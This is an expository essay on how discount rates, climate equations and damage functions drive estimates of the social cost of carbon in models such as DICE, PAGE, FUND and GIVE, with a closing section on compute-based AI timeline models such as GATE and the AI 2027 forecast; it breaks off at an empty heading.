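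Pindyck extended the argument in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017). He thought the models gave policymakers a false impression of knowledge and precision, and that running them thousands of times with random parameters would not help, because nobody knows the right probability distributions or even the right equations. He preferred a simpler approach in which experts directly estimate the chance of catastrophic outcomes and economists work out how much it would be worth paying to avoid them.

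John Weyant, who had run comparisons of energy and climate models at Stanford University for decades, defended the models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017). He valued them mainly for insight into how the parts of the problem fit together, and less for any single number they produced.

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended the models on more practical grounds in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017). United States agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of their regulations. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule because the government had counted the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero. An agency that gave up the models would still need a value for that benefit, and Metcalf and Stock wanted to improve the models rather than drop them.

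Pindyck was right about the damage functions, since Dietz and Stern could lower the warming at which half of output is lost from 18 °C to 4 °C without contradicting any observation of a world that warm. His alternative, asking experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, has the same weakness because the experts have no more data than the modelers. A modeler can also change one assumption and rerun the model, which nobody can do with an expert's judgment. Without a model, few people would have guessed that a little damage to productivity raises the carbon price much more than losing half of output at 6 °C does. The models are more useful for finding out what a carbon price depends on than for choosing the price.

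### Physics that outsiders could not check

The climate equations were harder to examine than the damage function, even for climate scientists. *On the physics of three integrated assessment models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) compared how DICE, PAGE and FUND calculate temperature. The United States government used FUND, which Richard Tol and David Anthoff develop, along with DICE and PAGE to estimate the social cost of carbon.

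All three models use simple, standard equations for the Earth's energy balance, but their authors wrote them in different notation and gave the parameters unfamiliar names. For example, the documentation for PAGE gives a most likely value of 30 years for the "half-life of global warming". In the equation, this is the time the climate takes to complete about 63 percent of its warming, so the half-life is about 21 years.

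Calel and Stainforth translated the parameters into physical quantities, which they could then compare with measurements. In the three models, warming the Earth's surface by 1 °C takes between 1.4 and 1.7 billion joules per square meter. A central estimate from the scientific literature was about 0.8 billion. If this estimate is right, the climate in all three models warms too slowly.

They then fed the same greenhouse-gas scenarios into the temperature equations of all three models. In the highest scenario, the forecasts differed by 0.4 °C in 2100 and 1.6 °C in 2300. The economic importance of these differences varied enormously with the discount rate and the damage function. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest damage estimates in that scenario, as a share of the present value of all future output:

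| Damage function | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Weitzman | 1.1% | 28.7% |

An economist who uses a discount rate of 5 percent and Nordhaus's damage function can safely ignore the disagreement about temperature, but with a rate of 2 percent and Weitzman's function, that disagreement makes a difference of more than a quarter of future output.

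Calel and Stainforth hoped that physical disagreements would be easier to resolve than ethical ones, since scientists can measure how fast the oceans take up heat. To remove such disagreements from a comparison, they gave FUND and PAGE the same physical values, and their temperature forecasts became almost identical. DICE still diverged after a few decades because it treats the deep ocean separately.

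### Warming that arrives too late

A model that puts warming too far in the future also exaggerates how much the discount rate matters. Suppose that a ton of emissions causes $1 of damage every year forever, starting in the tenth year. The present value of that damage is 3.7 times as high at a discount rate of 1.4 percent as at 4.1 percent. If the damage starts in the hundredth year instead, the ratio is about 40.

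In *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020) compared how long warming takes to peak in different models. They simulated the sudden release into the air of 100 billion tons of carbon, about ten years' worth of emissions, in 256 combinations of detailed climate models and in several economic models. In the climate models, temperature peaked after about ten years and then stayed almost constant. In the economic models, it peaked after 55 years in DICE-2013, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in DICE-2016.

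The response is fast because two slow ocean processes almost cancel out. Oceans take centuries to warm up, but over the same centuries they absorb carbon dioxide, which reduces the heating. In most of the economic models, carbon dioxide leaves the air too slowly at first and the temperature reacts too slowly to what remains.

To find out how much the delay matters, Dietz and colleagues built three versions of DICE-2016 that differ in the speed of warming but end up with about the same long-run temperature response. They ran each version with Nordhaus's discounting parameters and then with lower ones. The prices are for 2020, per ton of carbon dioxide:

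| Years until peak warming | Price with usual discounting | Price with lower discounting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | $27 | $40 | 50% |
| 56 | $23 | $37 | 59% |
| 112 | $18 | $30 | 68% |

A longer delay lowers the price and makes it more sensitive to discounting. On a logarithmic scale, the change in discounting affects the price 28 percent more when the delay is 112 years than when it is about ten.

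All of these increases are small compared with the tenfold increase in Nordhaus's swap, partly because private investors in these runs keep their usual discount rate and only the government uses the lower one, when it sets the carbon price. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the change. It gives the lower parameters as Stern's, ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, but reports a discount rate of 3.5 percent when growth is 2.5 percent. Under the Ramsey rule, Stern's values would give 2.6 percent, and 3.5 percent would require a ρ of 1 percent. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adopting Stern's parameters, but comparing short and long delays is still informative because all three versions went through the same change.

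### Two errors that offset each other

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, found errors in both parts of DICE-2016's climate module. In the model, too much carbon dioxide stays in the air, which makes the world too hot in the long run. The temperature also responds too slowly. The faster part of the warming has a time constant of 40 years, compared with four years in the average of the detailed climate models.

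Dietz and colleagues had recommended replacing the climate equations in economic models. Folini and colleagues disagreed, because they could correct most of the problem in DICE-2016 by changing the parameters of its existing equations. No one had thought to vary these parameters in the dispute over discounting.

They compared DICE-2016 with the corrected model at different discount rates. The social cost of carbon in DICE-2016 is about 20 percent too low when the discount rate is about 4 percentage points above the growth rate, and about 30 percent too high when it is only 1 point above. Narrowing the gap from 4 points to 1 therefore multiplies the cost by a factor about 1.6 times as large in DICE-2016 as in the corrected model. The two models agree when the gap is around 3 points.

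Two errors in DICE-2016's climate equations were hard to detect because their effects nearly cancel out at ordinary discount rates. The model warms too slowly, which makes a ton of emissions look less harmful, and it leaves too much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which makes a ton look more harmful. DICE-2016 also passed a common test in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year. Folini and colleagues found the errors by testing the carbon cycle and the temperature equations separately, with a sudden change in each.

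The errors affect the optimal temperature more than the optimal carbon price. Under the best policy, the world warms by more than 4 °C in DICE-2016 and about 3 °C in the corrected version, although the carbon prices are almost the same. Most of the extra warming comes 75 years or more into the future, when discounting makes preventing it worth almost nothing. Even an immediate end to industrial emissions cannot keep warming below 2 °C in DICE-2016, but it keeps warming below 1.7 °C in the corrected version. Dietz and colleagues similarly found that the cheapest way to stay below 2 °C required a 2020 carbon price of $143 with the climate equations of DICE-2016, and $48 with equations that match the detailed models.

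In Nordhaus's third run, combining a low ρ with a higher η left the carbon price almost unchanged. Folini and colleagues tested a wider range of such combinations, varying η from 0.5 to 2 and adjusting ρ to keep the discount rate the same at 2 percent growth. But growth slows in DICE, and the discount rate then falls further when η is high. The resulting costs of carbon differed by more than 50 percent in DICE-2016 and by less in the corrected version. Pairs of ρ and η that look equivalent today can therefore lead to different policies, and slow warming widens the difference.

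Correcting the average climate response does not remove the disagreement among climate scientists. Folini and colleagues found that the range of plausible climate models changes the social cost of carbon by a factor of about four with a quadratic damage function and almost eight with a cubic one. The larger factor is close to the effect of Stern's discounting in the swaps of 2006 and 2007.

### What a swap between similar models can miss

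Part of the apparent importance of discounting may have come from assumptions that both sides of the dispute shared. Nordhaus's swap of discount rates in DICE and Hope's in PAGE had each multiplied the carbon price by roughly eight to ten. Because different people had built the two models, these results seemed to confirm independently that discounting was the main issue. In the later versions of both models, however, the climate warms too slowly, and the economy keeps growing while climate damage takes a share of its output. These features push the harm into the distant future, where the discount rate has the most influence. If the 2006 and 2007 versions had the same faults, the two results were not independent confirmations.

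The size of that part is uncertain. Folini and colleagues measured an exaggeration by a factor of 1.6, but they did so for DICE-2016, which has a much longer delay than DICE-2013. Neither they nor Dietz and colleagues repeated Nordhaus's original swap with corrected climate equations. An exaggeration by a factor of 1.6 would leave most of a tenfold effect in place. Dietz and Stern also reported that a lower ρ would considerably raise optimal emission cuts even in their versions of DICE, where Nordhaus's own values already justified deep cuts.

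## What became of the dispute, 2018–2026

Nordhaus's parameter swaps had shown where much of his disagreement with Stern lay, but not which of them most economists agreed with. To find out, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues sent a short questionnaire in 2014 to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. Their paper, *Discounting disentangled* (2018), reports that 185 answered with numbers and another 12 only with comments.

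### Two percent, for different reasons

The experts recommended discount rates on goods of between 0 and 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. Thirty percent of them chose Stern's rate of 1.4 percent or a lower one, and 9 percent chose at least 4.5 percent, which Drupp and colleagues give as Nordhaus's long-term rate.

In the questionnaire, the experts also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. These ranges overlapped a good deal, so experts who preferred different rates could often accept the same one. A rate of 2 percent was acceptable to 77 percent of the experts, Stern's rate to 58 percent and Nordhaus's to 31 percent.

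They agreed much less about ρ. Although 38 percent chose a value of 0.1 percent or lower, as Stern had, the median was 0.5 percent, the mean 1.1 percent and the highest answer 8 percent. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the broad consensus the IPCC had reported on a value at or near zero.

The median answers fit the Ramsey rule closely. With ρ = 0.5 percent, η = 1 and growth of 1.6 percent, the rule gives a discount rate of 2.1 percent. Most individuals' answers did not fit it. When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each person's own parameters, the average result was 3.5 percent, while the average recommended rate was 2.3 percent. The calculated and recommended rates matched for 36 people, about one in five.

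Uncertainty about growth is one reason to recommend less than the rule implies. A planner who may turn out poorer than expected should put more aside, and in the simplest extension of the rule this lowers the discount rate by

½ · η · (η + 1) · σ²

where σ is the volatility of growth. With η = 1 and a standard σ of 3.6 percent, the reduction is only 0.13 percentage points. To explain the answers of the 97 experts who went below the rule, σ would have to be around 10 percent, so most of them probably had other reasons as well. People whose comments mentioned the growing scarcity of environmental goods, for instance, recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the rest.

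A modeler who swaps an expert's ρ and η into DICE will usually discount the future more heavily than that expert recommends, because the two parameters don't capture the expert's other reasons for a lower rate.

Economists also have no special training in what people owe to later generations. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, therefore sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave any numbers.

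| | Economists, median (mean) | Philosophers, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate on goods | 2.0% (2.3%) | 2.4% (2.3%) |
| ρ | 0.5% (1.1%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| η | 1.0 (1.4) | 1.3 (1.4) |
| Weight on ethics rather than market returns | 70% (61.5%) | 80% (78.5%) |

All but one of the philosophers would accept 2 percent. As a group, they chose lower values of ρ than the economists and put more weight on ethics, and both differences are statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in η or in the recommended discount rate, but with so few numerical answers, the tests could easily have missed a difference.

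The economists and philosophers differed more in their reasons than in the rates they recommended. Economists who disliked the standard welfare sum mostly wanted to refine it by adding uncertainty, inequality or goods that money cannot replace, while philosophers more often rejected adding up welfare at all. One philosopher thought time has no moral significance in itself, while another thought it acceptable to care more about people closer to us. A third wanted η to be zero where the present generation wrongfully harms later ones, as with climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. Yet half of the philosophers recommended a discount rate equal to the risk-free interest rate they expected in the market, compared with 27 percent of the economists.

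Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) gave the published version a more cautious title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They warn that the apparent agreement hides important differences over how to bring ethics into climate policy. A government that needs a number can use 2 percent without settling these differences. But such an agreement may not last, because new evidence can affect its supporters differently. If market interest rates rose to 4 percent, people who chose 2 percent because of the market would have to change their answer, while those who chose it on grounds of justice would not.

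### An updated DICE and the Paris targets

Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. His model at the time, DICE-2016, recommended letting the world warm by 3.5 °C by 2100, although governments had agreed in Paris three years earlier to stay well below 2 °C. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, kept Nordhaus's basic framework, updated one part after another, and recorded how the best policy changed. They did this with Nordhaus's discounting and with the median answers from the 2014 survey, ρ = 0.5 percent and η = 1:

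| Version of DICE (changes add up) | Best warming in 2100, Nordhaus's discounting | Best warming in 2100, median ρ and η |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5 °C | 2.4 °C |
| New carbon cycle and temperature equations | just under 3 °C | – |
| Higher damage | 2.2 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0 °C | about 1.5 °C |
| Carbon removal from 2050, limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0 °C | 1.4 °C |

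The new climate equations corrected the faults that climate scientists had found in DICE. The new damage function is still quadratic, but the loss from 3 °C of warming is now 6.7 percent of output instead of 2.1 percent. The function is based on a literature survey that corrected for studies reusing each other's estimates, a problem that had affected the survey behind DICE-2016.

Even without any change in discounting, the other updates lower the model's optimal warming from 3.5 to 2.0 °C. Hänsel and colleagues still call discounting the most influential single update. Changing it alone lowers optimal warming by 1.1 °C in the original model, but by only another 0.6 °C once the other updates are in place. The climate and damage updates together are therefore more useful for judging whether the Paris targets make economic sense than the argument between Stern and Nordhaus.

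The carbon price rises from $39 per ton of carbon dioxide in DICE-2016 to $82 with all the updates and Nordhaus's discounting, and then to $208 with the median ρ and η. On a logarithmic scale, the change in discounting accounts for 56 percent of the total increase. Unlike the other updates, the climate updates lowered both the best temperature and the price.

Part of the path to 2 °C rests on assumptions rather than better evidence. The lower emissions of methane and other gases come from a scenario in which the world already pursues a strict climate target, and DICE-2016 leaves out the cost of cutting them. That change lowers warming by about 0.2 °C under Nordhaus's discounting. The model also assumes that every country cooperates and that nothing unexpected happens. Hänsel and colleagues point out that keeping warming below 2 °C with near certainty would take stricter policies.

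They also ran the updated model once for each of 173 experts, using that expert's ρ and η. The best policy kept warming in 2100 below 2 °C in 76 percent of the runs and below 1.5 °C in 32 percent. Leaving out the most extreme 5 percent of runs, carbon prices for 2020 ranged from $17 to $520. Every run used the same assumptions about climate, damage and technology, so discounting alone can still change the price thirtyfold.

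Because the range is so wide, the method of combining the answers matters. The $208 price uses the median ρ and the median η, taken separately, a pair that few of the experts may have chosen. Taking the median result of the 173 runs in each year instead gives a price of $101. Hänsel and colleagues cite voting theories that support each method, and the choice changes the price by as much as all their updates to the climate, damage and technology parts of the model did under Nordhaus's discounting.

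### Nordhaus revises his own model

In DICE-2023, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus lowered the optimal warming in 2100 to 2.6 °C. They replaced the model's carbon cycle with a version of FAIR, the simple climate model that Hänsel and colleagues had used three years earlier. Evidence settled the question of the carbon cycle, and neither side seems to have defended the old equations.

Damage estimates were more contentious. Barrage and Nordhaus arrived at a loss of 3.1 percent at 3 °C by adding 1.6 percent from a review of published studies, 1 percent from a study of tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes irreversibly), and their own allowance of 0.5 percent for whatever the studies had left out. They describe the new damage coefficient as almost twice that of DICE-2016, but their 3.1 percent loss is only about one and a half times the 2.1 percent that Hänsel and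 colleagues report for the old model.

DICE-2023 also uses the literature survey that gave Hänsel and colleagues 6.7 percent, as an alternative case. Barrage and Nordhaus read the survey's preferred estimates as implying about 9 percent. Experts who start from much the same literature can therefore get 3.1, 6.7 or 9 percent, depending on which studies they trust and how they combine them.

The treatment of discounting changed twice. In the working paper of April 2023, Barrage and Nordhaus cut ρ from 1.5 to 1.0 percent because market interest rates had fallen, which lowered the average discount rate for this century from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. In the journal version they started from a risk-free rate of 2 percent and added a premium for risk:

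2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%

The 5 percent is the extra return investors get for holding risky assets across the whole economy. The 0.5 is the "climate beta", which measures how far the payoff from climate policy rises and falls with the economy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the whole market). Another correction, for uncertainty about long-run growth, lowers the rate as time passes. If η were 1, the correction would take half a percentage point off the rate after a century.

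Nordhaus's risk-free rate now equals the survey's median, which was also for a risk-free rate. Most of the gap between 2 and 4.5 percent comes from the beta, which hardly figured in the quarrel over future generations, although Weitzman had raised it in 2007. In DICE-2023, the cost of a ton rises from $50 in the standard optimal run to $176 with a constant rate of 2 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus admit that estimates of the beta have a "thin empirical basis". If the worst climate damage coincided with economic collapse, the beta could be negative, which would put the discount rate below 2 percent.

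The dispute shifted partly from how much future people count to how climate damage and economic growth are related, which data can at least inform. This is probably the clearest benefit of identifying the source of the disagreement. The agreement on 2 percent owes less to persuasion, because Nordhaus still takes his rates from markets, as he did in 1992, and market rates have fallen toward Stern's.

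The choice of target also affects total welfare in DICE-2023 less than one might expect after years of argument. Compared with current policies, the best policy makes the world $120 trillion richer in present value, and a strict 2 °C limit makes it $107 trillion richer. The $13 trillion difference is about 0.2 percent of the total value of future consumption. With either a 2 percent discount rate or the higher damage function, the 2 °C limit passes the model's cost-benefit test outright.

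### Why estimates of the carbon cost went up

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen over the years. Lower discount rates could explain the rise, so *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (2021) compares only estimates that share the same ρ. At 1, 2 and 3 percent, the estimates still differ significantly between periods, so something besides ρ has changed. At 0 percent, they vary too much for a trend to be visible.

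*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gives a breakdown for one large increase. Its open-source model, GIVE, replaces every major part of DICE-2016, and the team behind it made the changes in steps:

| Step | Cost per ton of CO2 | Share of increase in dollars | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 | | |
| New climate model, growth and emissions, discount rate starting at 3% | $59 | 11% | 20% |
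| New damage functions | $80 | 15% | 21% |
| Discount rate starting at 2% | $185 | 74% | 58% |

The 74 percent figure again depends on the order of the changes. If the lower discount rate had come first and still multiplied the cost by 2.3, it would have accounted for 41 percent of the increase. None of these shares isolates discounting perfectly, because the first step also changes the discounting method, but discounting is still the largest single cause on either scale.

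At the same discount rate, GIVE and DICE-2023 produce similar estimates: $80 and $87 at 3 percent, and $185 and $176 at 2 percent. The agreement could be partly luck, because the totals are made up so differently. In GIVE, deaths from heat account for $90 of the $185 and farming for $84, though the farming figure could be anywhere from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263. Rising seas add only $2, because in the model every stretch of coast adapts in the cheapest way. GIVE leaves out biodiversity, conflict, migration and lost productivity at work, whereas DICE-2023 adds a round-number allowance for omitted damages.

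Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, gives another reason for caution. He finds that a small network of authors in a few countries dominates the literature, and that journals and researchers may have favored high estimates. His own central estimate is $200 to $250 per ton of carbon dioxide. (The abstract says per ton of carbon, but its conversion shows that the units were switched.) Tol attributes the upward trend in estimates to changing ethical views, and finds that ρ and η affect the estimates more than the total damage assumed at 2.5 °C does. Estimates are much higher, though, if warming slows economic growth instead of only reducing output.

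Other structural changes can have effects just as large. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025), a review of the field, describes versions of DICE in which the climate may tip at an unknown time. With five tipping points that can trigger one another, the initial cost of carbon is nearly eight times as high, an effect about as large as that of Stern's parameters in the swaps of 2006 and 2007. Most of the extra cost reflects the value of preventing or delaying tipping, so in the simpler case of a single tipping point, the cost falls sharply once tipping has happened.

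Cai also describes models that replace η with two parameters, one for differences in consumption over time and one for risk. When growth is uncertain, greater aversion to risk can then raise or lower the cost of carbon, depending on the other parameter. The length of a model's time step also affects the results, though nobody in 2007 listed it among the causes of the dispute. Earlier versions of DICE, including the one Nordhaus used for his published swap, moved forward ten years at a time, which can raise the best carbon tax by up to about 50 percent compared with yearly steps.

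In 2024 the economist Frances Moore and her colleagues tried to account for these differences all at once. They collected 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies and asked researchers in the field which model structures and discount rates they considered realistic. Excluding the most extreme values, the published estimates averaged $132 per ton. Moore's team then used a statistical model to predict what the estimates would have been with the experts' preferred structures and discount rates, and the average was $283. Most published models leave out features that the people who build them think should be included.

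### How much does a degree cost?

By the mid-2020s, the largest disagreement was over how much damage warming does. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimate that 1 °C of warming reduces world output by more than 20 percent in the long run, and that a ton of carbon dioxide does more than $1,200 of harm. In DICE-2023, 3 °C of warming reduces output by 3.1 percent.

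The gap comes mainly from the temperature measure each study uses. Earlier studies typically compared countries to see whether output falls in those that have an unusually warm year. This method cannot detect harm that hits all countries at once, because there is no unaffected country for comparison. Bilal and Känzig instead examine how output changes after years when the whole planet is unusually warm for natural reasons. They find that global temperature tracks storms, droughts and other extremes much better than a country's own temperature does.

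Using global temperature also weakens their method, because it provides only one observation a year and a few dozen in total, so a recession that happens to follow a warm year can look like climate damage. Estimating the effects of permanent warming from a brief warm spell is another large extrapolation, since people may adapt to a lasting change, or its harm may build up. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, treat the study as a challenge to the conventional way of estimating damage.

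The working paper's estimates have also changed between versions. One version put the loss at 12 percent of output per degree and the cost of a ton at $1,065. A November 2024 draft gave the same loss but a cost of $1,367. The latest version puts the loss at over 20 percent per degree, but its cost is lower than the November draft's. All of these costs are several times higher than GIVE's $185. Lazarus (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, compared GIVE's figure with an early figure of $1,056 when he discussed the study at a conference in June 2024. A factor of six or seven between damage estimates is not much smaller than the factor of eight to ten that Stern's discounting produced in the original swaps.

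Such estimates can be fragile. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz reported in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19 percent within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions. Other economists found that the result depended heavily on faulty data for a single country, Uzbekistan, in the late 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. The three researchers corrected the data and changed their method. Their new estimate of the mid-century loss was almost as large but much less certain, and they retracted the article in December 2025.

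Outsiders found the error because they had the data and could rerun the analysis without one country. Nobody could have found it by varying the parameters of a climate-economy model, since the modeler sees only the finished damage function. So far, estimates of damage have spread further apart while recommended discount rates cluster around 2 percent, even though disagreements about damage concern facts and ought to be easier to settle than disagreements about ethics.

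### The official American number

Governments need a social cost of carbon even while economists disagree about the discount rate, and the United States has used several values. Federal agencies used a social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, and for years the best-known value was about $51 per ton, at a discount rate of 3 percent. During Donald Trump's first term, officials recalculated it at 7 percent, a change that Nesje and colleagues note divides the cost by seven. New York State raised its own figure from $40 to $125 by using 2 percent instead of 3.

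In December 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central estimate of $190 per ton for the social cost of carbon, using a 2 percent discount rate. Its estimates were $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. GIVE was one of the models behind these figures. Its developers had justified the 2 percent rate by the long fall in interest rates and by the survey of economists. The survey's findings thus reached official policy nine years after the economists completed it.

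On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump signed an order that disbanded the government's working group on the cost of greenhouse gases and withdrew its estimates. In it, he called the calculation politicized and poorly founded in science, and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping it. In the meantime, agencies were to follow guidance from 2003, which recommends discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. In May 2025, the White House told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse-gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it.

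Evidence had changed the climate equations in DICE and helped bring Nordhaus's risk-free rate down to 2 percent. But the official cost of a ton of carbon dioxide went from $190 to no figure for most purposes in less than a year and a half because of an election, not because of a new estimate of damage, growth or interest rates.

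## Shared models in the debate over AI timelines, 2020–2026

Since 2020, people who forecast AI have built shared models of their own. Most of these models let a reader enter different assumptions and get a new forecast date within seconds.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated an influential early shared model in a 2020 draft report. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone would be able to afford it. She measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer, and based her estimates on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP, to that performed over the whole of evolution. Readers who disagreed with her could change the weight on each estimate, the price of computing, the growth of spending and the pace of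 better algorithms. Her own settings gave a median arrival date of about 2050 for such an AI, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included the economy in his 2023 model. In it, AI that can do part of people's work attracts investment and speeds up research, which leads to further AI progress. His main new parameter was the "FLOP gap", the difference between the computation needed to automate all tasks and that needed to automate the first substantial share. A small gap makes the change abrupt. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that some of Davidson's key estimates were badly off, and that correcting them moves his median from about 2040 to about 2030. If so, the difference between his 2040 and another forecaster's 2030 would reflect mistaken inputs rather than a difference in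 outlook.

Newer models reuse parts of Cotra's and Davidson's. One combines Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI with Davidson's estimate of the gap in computation between partial and full automation of cognitive tasks. Others use measurements of what AI systems can do instead of Cotra's comparisons with biology.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model of AI

The research group Epoch AI calls the model in *GATE* (2025) an integrated assessment model, and its structure resembles that of DICE. In the model, investment produces more capable AI, AI takes over tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

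The first of its three modules turns money into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If S is software efficiency and I is yearly spending on software research, then

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−0.32) · I^0.14

where θ is a constant that matches recent progress. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only about 10 percent, and each doubling of efficiency already achieved lowers it by about 20 percent. Hardware follows a similar equation. Buying chips faster costs disproportionately more, and 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

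The second module turns effective compute into automation. At the start, AI can do 10 percent of all tasks. The share stays there until compute C reaches a threshold C₀, and then rises to 100 percent at a level C₁:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

The default for C₁ is Cotra's central estimate of 10^36.5 FLOP. With the default gap, C₀ is roughly 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond C₀ automates another 15 percent of tasks. AI systems can also handle harder tasks by computing for longer on each one. At the default settings, this lets a system trained with 10^34 FLOP do the same tasks as one trained with 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

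The third module is a standard economic growth model in which tasks are complements, so a shortage of labor for some tasks limits the gains from abundant labor for others. If AI supplied unlimited labor for a third of the tasks and people stayed in their old jobs, the economy's total labor input would rise by a factor of only 1.9. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, it would rise by a factor of about 35.

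### What the planner's preferences do

Like DICE, GATE has a planner who maximizes discounted welfare. (Here ρ still means pure time preference, which the paper writes as β. The paper uses ρ for how easily one task can replace another.) In GATE, the planner's investments determine when automation happens, so ρ and η affect the forecast date itself. A higher ρ makes the planner less willing to give up consumption now for chips and research, which delays automation.

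A higher η also discourages investment, because it reduces the value of becoming very rich. With the default η of 1.45, a tenfold rise in consumption gives a person 65 percent of the welfare they would gain from unlimited consumption. At η = 2, it gives 90 percent. A planner with η = 2 would therefore sacrifice little today to make people a hundred times richer instead of ten times.

The default for ρ is 5 percent, which is high. With consumption per person growing by 2 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives

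r = 5% + 1.45 × 2% = 7.9%

well above Nordhaus's 5.5 percent. Epoch AI justifies the 5 percent by pointing to studies of the rates that governments use to appraise projects, which run from 3 to 7 percent. Those are normally rates on goods, and they already allow for growth. GATE applies the figure to welfare, and η then discounts for growth a second time. To get an r of 5 percent at 2 percent growth, ρ would have to be 2.1 percent, which is below the model's recommended range of 3 to 7 percent. Stern's 0.1 percent is far outside it.

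It is also unclear whose preferences the model should use. Predicting when automation will happen requires values that describe how investors behave, even if those values are unfair to later generations. If a reader instead sets ρ, the rate of pure time preference, near zero on ethical grounds, the model gives the date that a patient planner would choose.

### What moves the date in GATE

According to the paper, the FLOP gap is the main influence on how fast automation proceeds once it starts. The date of full automation also depends heavily on C₁, which the paper puts between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, a range of eight powers of ten. The paper estimates that compute has recently grown by 0.5 powers of ten a year and software efficiency by 0.4. If both trends continued, covering the range would take about nine years, and with compute growth alone it would take 16. The model's planner can go faster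 or slower than this, so these figures only illustrate how much the uncertainty in C₁ matters.

An optional setting accounts for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research. At its default value, it divides the effect of research spending by eight. Another setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it is complete, which leads to more cautious investment.

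Epoch AI lists many limits. The model leaves out data, which may run out, and technical progress outside AI. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, lets displaced workers either move freely to other tasks or never work again, and has no competing companies. It also reduces all progress in algorithms to a single number. The paper cites work suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. This could be a serious problem at the default settings. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient, the default ceiling, a run of 10^34 effective FLOP would still take 10^30 physical FLOP. (The paper's text gives the ceiling as 100,000 and its table gives 10,000.)

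Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results are conditional forecasts rather than its own views, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

### Two thresholds and one curve

The AI Futures Project published the best-known timeline model in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a story about AI becoming superhuman within two years. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

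The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds, say, 80 percent of the time. This length is the AI's time horizon. In early 2025 it was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters' central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months.

Lifland and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic disagreed about how long the horizon of a superhuman coder would have to be. Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at 10 years, 80 times as long. Each gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On one, the doubling time stays the same. On the other, every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the first n doublings take

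4.5 · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this total approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever its initial value. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year and ignoring any help that AI gives to research, the two curves lead to these waiting times:

| Starting horizon and threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
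|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, Jurkovic's 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes, Lifland's 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds, Jurkovic's 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed greatly about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do, but their forecast dates were close because both used the accelerating curve. Their disagreement moves the date by less than eight months on that curve, compared with more than two years on the steady curve.

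### titotal's critique

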